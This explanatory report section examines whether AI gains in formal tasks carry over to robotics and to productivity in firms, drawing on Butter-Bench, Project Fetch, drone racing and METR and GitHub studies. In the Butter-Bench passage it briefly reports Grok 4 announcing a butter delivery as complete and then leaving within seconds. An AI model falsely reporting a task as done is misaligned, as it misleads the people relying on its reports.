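| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
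| Wait until the customer confirms taking the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 27% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 27% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average. The robot had nothing to grasp, so poor dexterity cannot explain the low scores. The models misread maps and photographs, misjudged small movements, and ignored the person they were serving. For example, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and began returning to its charger six seconds later. Some successes were accidental. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% on the route, but it kept trying to steer the robot straight through walls until the robot happened to drift around a corner.

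Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained to reason about physical space for robots, averaged 27% in this test, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. This doesn't show that the extra training is useless, because the robotics model responded about as fast as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and may have been built on it.

With five attempts per task, one lucky run adds 20 percentage points to a task's success rate. Newer models might also do much better, and some errors are easy to correct. The models tried to drive down stairs until the researchers told them that the robot had wheels. But on another occasion, a model approached some stairs to photograph them as a warning and drove over the edge.

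Sharrock and colleagues think the second model, which controls the movements, is what limits robots at jobs such as folding clothes and unloading dishwashers. The robot maker Figure used a planner with seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading language models have. If Sharrock and colleagues are right, a planner better at mathematics would have done little for those jobs.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

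*Project Fetch* (Anthropic, 2025) tested a different use of reasoning, writing the software that controls a robot. Eight Anthropic employees who were not robotics experts spent a day programming four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. Four of them, chosen at random, worked with Claude. Their team completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

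Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and reading its sensors. The robot allowed several kinds of connection, and some of the online information was wrong. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest method and needed a hint from the organisers. That team was faster, however, at writing a program to steer the robot and at tracking the robot's position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

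In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the programming tasks to do alone. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved commands. The model took just under ten minutes on the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. Less than a year earlier, Claude Opus 4.1, working alone, could not get past connecting to the robot.

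Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but it didn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People who steered the robot by hand learned to do this by watching where the ball went after each nudge and quickly correcting the next one. A researcher with more robotics experience also programmed a robot to do it, so neither the hardware nor using code made the task impossible.

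Ilie and colleagues say the improvement came from general scaling, not from an effort to make Claude better at robotics. This is some of the most direct evidence that general AI progress carries over to physical work without special training. But most of the improvement was in ordinary software work, such as finding the right connection and writing code that runs the first time. The test did not include low-level control of the robot's legs. Anthropic trains its models heavily on programming, so the gain may be near transfer from coding to a new device, with little contribution from mathematics.

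### The price of practice

If mathematics does not teach a model to nudge a ball, the model could practise with a robot instead, but this is slow. In the reinforcement learning experiment by Huan and colleagues, the model made about 1.1 million attempts at mathematics problems. A robot that needed one minute per attempt, including the time to put everything back in place, would have to run without stopping for just over two years to make as many.

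A company could use a hundred robots and finish in about eight days, but it would have to buy them, repair them and keep people out of their way. Mistakes with robots can also be physically dangerous in a way that a wrong step in a proof is not. In the first phase of Project Fetch, the team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot just in time.

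According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude can speed up the design of proteins on a computer, but testing the designs in a laboratory still takes weeks. Some equipment is also too valuable for trial and error. For *Beyond the Desk* (2026), researchers interviewed 12 scientists who do hands-on work in fields such as nuclear fusion and biochemistry. The scientists' reasons for not using AI in this work included the risk of errors in high-stakes experiments, cramped or restricted workplaces, and AI's lack of tacit knowledge.

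Measuring progress in physical work is also slow. The trial with 153 beginners cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026). Four new leading models came out during the trial. Evidence about physical work will therefore usually describe older models, whereas a developer can run a mathematics benchmark on a new model in a day.

### A champion drone trained in simulation

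Training a robot in a simulator can take little time and computing power. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann and colleagues trained a system called Swift to fly a small drone through a course of gates. Swift is a small neural network that only flies drones, not a language model. It practised for 100 million steps in a simulator, which took about 50 minutes on one desktop computer. It then raced real drones against three human champions, won 15 of 25 races and flew the fastest lap.

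The simulator gave Swift most of the properties of a formal domain. Equations determined how the drone moved. The training program had the drone's exact position and speed, and it could detect immediately whether the drone had passed a gate or crashed. A crash did no damage, and the program could restart the drone from any position. The course also stayed the same however much Swift practised on it.

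The simulator could not copy the world exactly. If real motors produce 5% less thrust than simulated ones, a drone set to hover will sink about 25 centimetres in one second and a metre in two, unless it corrects itself. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore recorded some real flights, measured how they differed from the simulation and added those differences to the simulator before training Swift further. Another common remedy is to vary the simulated weight, friction and lighting at random, so that a skill has to work under many conditions.

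These methods work best when a few equations describe the important parts of a task. Air resistance is difficult to model, but a racing drone touches nothing in normal flight. By contrast, a robot folding a shirt has to handle cloth that can crumple in countless ways. In one Butter-Bench task, the customer had moved away from the place marked on the map. Sharrock and colleagues used a real building because they did not trust simulations to reproduce such unpredictable conditions. Swift shows how large the gain can be when a simulator is good enough, though Robin Hanson's remark on Overcoming Bias that simulators have brought only limited gains in physical work may be right on average.

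### What is easy for people and hard for machines

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that this was because evolution had improved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People therefore find seeing and moving easy and don't notice how complicated they are.

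Project Fetch fits this observation closely. People struggled for hours to connect to the robot but soon learned to nudge a ball, while Opus 4.7 connected quickly but struggled with the ball. In Butter-Bench, every human operator noticed that the customer was missing, and no model did. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) still lists embodiment, the ability to act through a physical body, among people's measurable advantages over AI.

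Two other results fit Moravec's observation less well. Drone racing depends almost entirely on seeing and moving, yet a machine beat champions at it after less than an hour of simulated practice. In the biology trial, many attempts failed at a step that required only reasoning on a computer, which AI should do well if Moravec was right. The ease of practice explains the drone result better than the difference between thinking and moving does, as the argument that skill depends on quick feedback would predict. On that view, robots' trouble with laundry is not permanent, but overcoming it will take either a good simulator of cloth or a lot of practice on real clothes.

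## AI use in firms and across the economy

Companies already pay for AI, so researchers can look for its effects on how long ordinary tasks take, how much people produce and what their employers earn. They have studied programmers most closely. One would also expect large effects in programming first, because much of it is formal and AI has improved at it quickly.

### A coin toss for each task

In METR's first trial, AI slowed experienced programmers down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025) recruited 16 people who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each. One was to fix a sentence splitter that counted every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. A simulated coin toss decided whether the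 programmer could use AI for each task.

The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast that AI would shorten them by almost 40%.

The trial was a hard test for AI. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers already knew the projects very well. Over half the programmers had never used Cursor, the trial's main AI tool. The main models were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to later models or other settings.

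In earlier field experiments, three companies gave randomly chosen programmers an early AI tool that suggests code as they type. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 4,867 programmers, those who used the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. But programmers can also complete more tasks by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by defining its tasks before random assignment.

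### Programmers who won't work without AI

From August 2025, METR (2026) ran a second trial in which 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the new programmers, the estimate was 4% shorter, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

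METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One programmer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand.

This kind of selection can hide much of the effect. Suppose a programmer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for 30 of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 15% of the total time. If the programmer withholds 20 of those 30 tasks from the trial, the measured saving would be only about 6%. The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important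 or daunting to risk doing without AI.

Some programmers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they did something else while an agent was running. METR believes that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but its data are very weak evidence of how much. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), started from an overall speed-up of 6% and reached about 20% after adjusting for missing tasks and programmers. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large effect.

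Asking people how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. For questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value gains can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that matter little, such as building an interactive dashboard that would have taken a researcher too long to build by hand.

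Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Many of them presumably knew how badly programmers had judged their speed in the first trial.

### Twice as many changes, half as much reading

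Company records avoid the problem of faulty self-reports. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Average output more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, but only in the tenth month after the announcement. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

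AI caused only part of the increase. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. One stricter method gave an average gain of about 14%.

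The initial gain from adoption was about 12%, and most of the rest came as developers used the tools more. Output rose by 44% in projects begun since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the rise in older projects could have been due to chance. This fits METR's first result, which came from old and complicated projects.

Colleagues could not keep up with the extra code. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But code can also become harder to maintain, which would take longer to show.

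This company may be unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed those written with AI less often than others, by a median of 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when every contributor was weighted equally, so it probably came from a few very active contributors.

### From lines of code to finished software

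*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, through every stage from writing a line to releasing a program. It compared each programmer who adopted AI with a similar one active in the same week a year earlier, because many current programmers who appeared not to use AI might be using it privately. The table adds up the effects of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

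| Stage | Output after adopting AI (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Programmers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Part of the drop from the top row to the bottom row is an artefact, because AI tends to write more lines of code for the same job. The figure for releases also leaves out agents that work alone, since they cannot release a program. Even without those agents' commits, commits would have risen by about 145%.

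The fall suggests that writing code was not the main thing holding back most releases. People also have to decide what to build, test it, review it and judge when it is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and the human work at the next stage. This means that if code became 10% cheaper relative to that work, programmers would use only about 2.5% more code per hour of that work. They fitted this figure to the results for autocomplete alone and describe their model as highly stylised.

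App store data show a further drop-off between the release of apps and their use. About 100,000 new iPhone apps appeared in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025. But the total number of ratings for each month's new apps in their first three months did not grow, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the additional apps are not reaching users, either because they are poor or because they are hard to find.

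That conclusion may be slightly too harsh. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of new apps with that many ratings still grows by a third. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which might be where AI helps most.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) analyzed 30 million commits in *Who is using AI to code?* and found an even wider gap between use and output. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised output by only 3.6%.

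### When one part of a job gets faster

A simple formula shows how large improvements in one part of a job can produce small ones overall:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. The rest of the work, 1 − f, takes as long as before.

| Share of work affected (f) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
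|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.54 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

The Hungarian news site Infostart applies the same arithmetic to the cost of research. If solving problems makes up 70% of a project's cost and AI cuts that portion by 90%, the same budget will pay for about 2.7 times as many projects. This assumes the cost of choosing problems and checking answers stays the same. In medicine, clinical trials would still take their usual time.

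If AI speeds up only a fifth of the work, the whole job can never become more than 1.25 times as fast, however capable the system is. Making that fifth a thousand times as fast, rather than ten times, would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.22 to 1.25, so the improvement in AI would be hard to see in the firm's accounts.

The overall result therefore does not show how capable the AI is. A firm that works 1.22 times as fast may have a system that does a fifth of the work ten times as fast, or a much weaker one that does 70% of the work 1.35 times as fast. A better model would hardly help in the first case but could help a great deal in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring each part of the work separately.

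The GitHub study did roughly that. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose by 30%, coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release, and even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. This estimate uses commits to measure coding speed and assumes that the other work stayed the same, but at the software company faster coding created more work for reviewers.

Transfer depends mainly on f, the share of work that AI speeds up. This share grows when AI also learns tasks such as testing a product with customers or judging which of their complaints matter. Getting better only at formal tasks increases s, the speedup on work AI already helps with. Demirer and colleagues found some growth in f. Autocomplete raised pull requests by only 11%, while coding agents, which also took over part of the later work, raised them by much more.

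### How many firms use AI

Estimates of how many American businesses use AI range from a quarter to almost nine in ten. The Census Bureau's survey is the most representative, but its question changed in November 2025. The old question covered only AI used in producing goods or services, while the new one covers any business function, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). On the new question, the share rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in late September and early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, it would reach half of all firms in about three more years.

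Most firms are small, and large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of firms using AI understates the share of people who work at one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, finds that the 18% of firms using AI last winter accounted for 32% of employment. In the results published on 22 October, which Willison (2026) charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

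Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. The actual share by early October was slightly higher.

Other sources measure AI use by individuals or AI purchases by businesses. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Some of them may use it without their employer's knowledge. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product by September, based on data from the finance company Ramp, whose customers may not be typical.

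Reported AI use can also be shallow. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 owners who had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of these, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations. Among users, the share applying it to financial analysis and planning rose from 18% to 42% in two years, while the share using it to write marketing copy fell. The owners evidently find AI useful for more than writing, though the survey did not measure the quality of the analysis.

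### Profits, revenue and young workers

AI use has grown more than its reported effect on profits. According to Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026*, 40% of respondents to McKinsey's August 2026 survey at companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. Only 37% of all respondents reported a positive effect on earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as the year before.

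Flat profits are weak evidence that AI does not work. If every company in an industry cuts its costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers. A company that began using agents this year may still be paying for training and for running the old system alongside the new one. But if most companies were gaining a lot from AI, two straight years of reported flat profits would be hard to explain.

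Productivity statistics could capture gains that customers receive. The economist Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026 that a large upward revision to the aggregate data showed signs of AI's effect, which earlier figures had not. He does not consider this settled, and productivity can rise for many other reasons.

The revenue of AI companies shows what customers are willing to pay. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. By August 2026 it had doubled to more than $40 billion, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Its competitor Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65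 billion, source says*. Robin Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias in early November that AI revenue had plateaued at a level far too low to justify current spending on AI, but the reported figures contradict the claim of a plateau, at least up to the summer.

Hanson may still be right that revenue is too low for the spending. Fullstory cites a forecast that the world will spend $2.7 trillion on AI in 2026. Some of that presumably buys equipment that will last for years, so comparing the total with one year's revenue is unfair. Revenue also measures what customers pay, not what they gain. At the software company with the doubling target, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, and its AI cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

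The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among people at the start of their careers. In an August update to their Stanford research, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find no widespread displacement of workers, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Employers may be hiring fewer beginners because AI can do their tasks, or because they expect it to soon. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added some.

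### Slow firms or limited ability

These modest effects have two main explanations. AI may be much worse at the rest of a company's work than at mathematics and code. Or it may already be able to do much more than firms use it for, because firms take years to reorganise, review its work and learn to trust it.

Computers are the usual precedent for delayed gains from a new technology. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Hao He and colleagues point out that investment in computers paid off only when companies also changed how they worked and taught new skills. The slow climb after a 12% start at the company they studied looks similar. The precedent shows that a useful technology can have slow effects, although a technology of little use would have them too.

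The GitHub study suggests that better models, rather than practice, caused much of the later gain. Demirer and colleagues tracked programmers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. The tool's effect on their commits stabilized under two successive models, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. The programmers had been using the tool for months by then, so a sudden improvement in their skill is unlikely. If the earlier models were the limit, their lack of ability explains at least part of the earlier shortfall. Hao He and colleagues could not separate the effects of better models and practice, because each new model arrived while developers were also using AI more.

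Slow review can reflect real problems with AI output rather than excessive caution. In METR's study of mergeable code, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automatic tests. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* quotes Demirer as saying that some bottlenecks are tasks people have to do because AI is not good at them. Other bottlenecks, such as layers of approval, are unrelated to what AI can do.

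New companies would provide a good test of whether adjustment or AI's ability is the main obstacle. A reader replied to Hanson that start-ups can act on new information faster than established firms. They also have no old processes to replace, so if adjustment is the main obstacle, start-ups built around AI should soon produce far more per employee than older competitors in many industries. If ability is the obstacle, the tasks that AI cannot do will limit start-ups too.

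A large company could also run an experiment by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams and leaving everything else unchanged. If those teams immediately finished much more work, the old model had been the limit. If output rose only after the teams changed how they worked, the limit had been how the company organised its work. To find out whether its reviewers are too cautious, the company could let randomly chosen low-risk changes through without human review and count the faults that appear over the following year.

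Neither experiment would show whether training on mathematics contributed to the gains, because developers also train their models on code and office work. Comparing departments in the same company would come closer to showing this. If programmers and sales staff had used AI for equally long, with similar support and freedom to reorganise, and only the programmers produced more, slow adjustment could not easily explain the difference.
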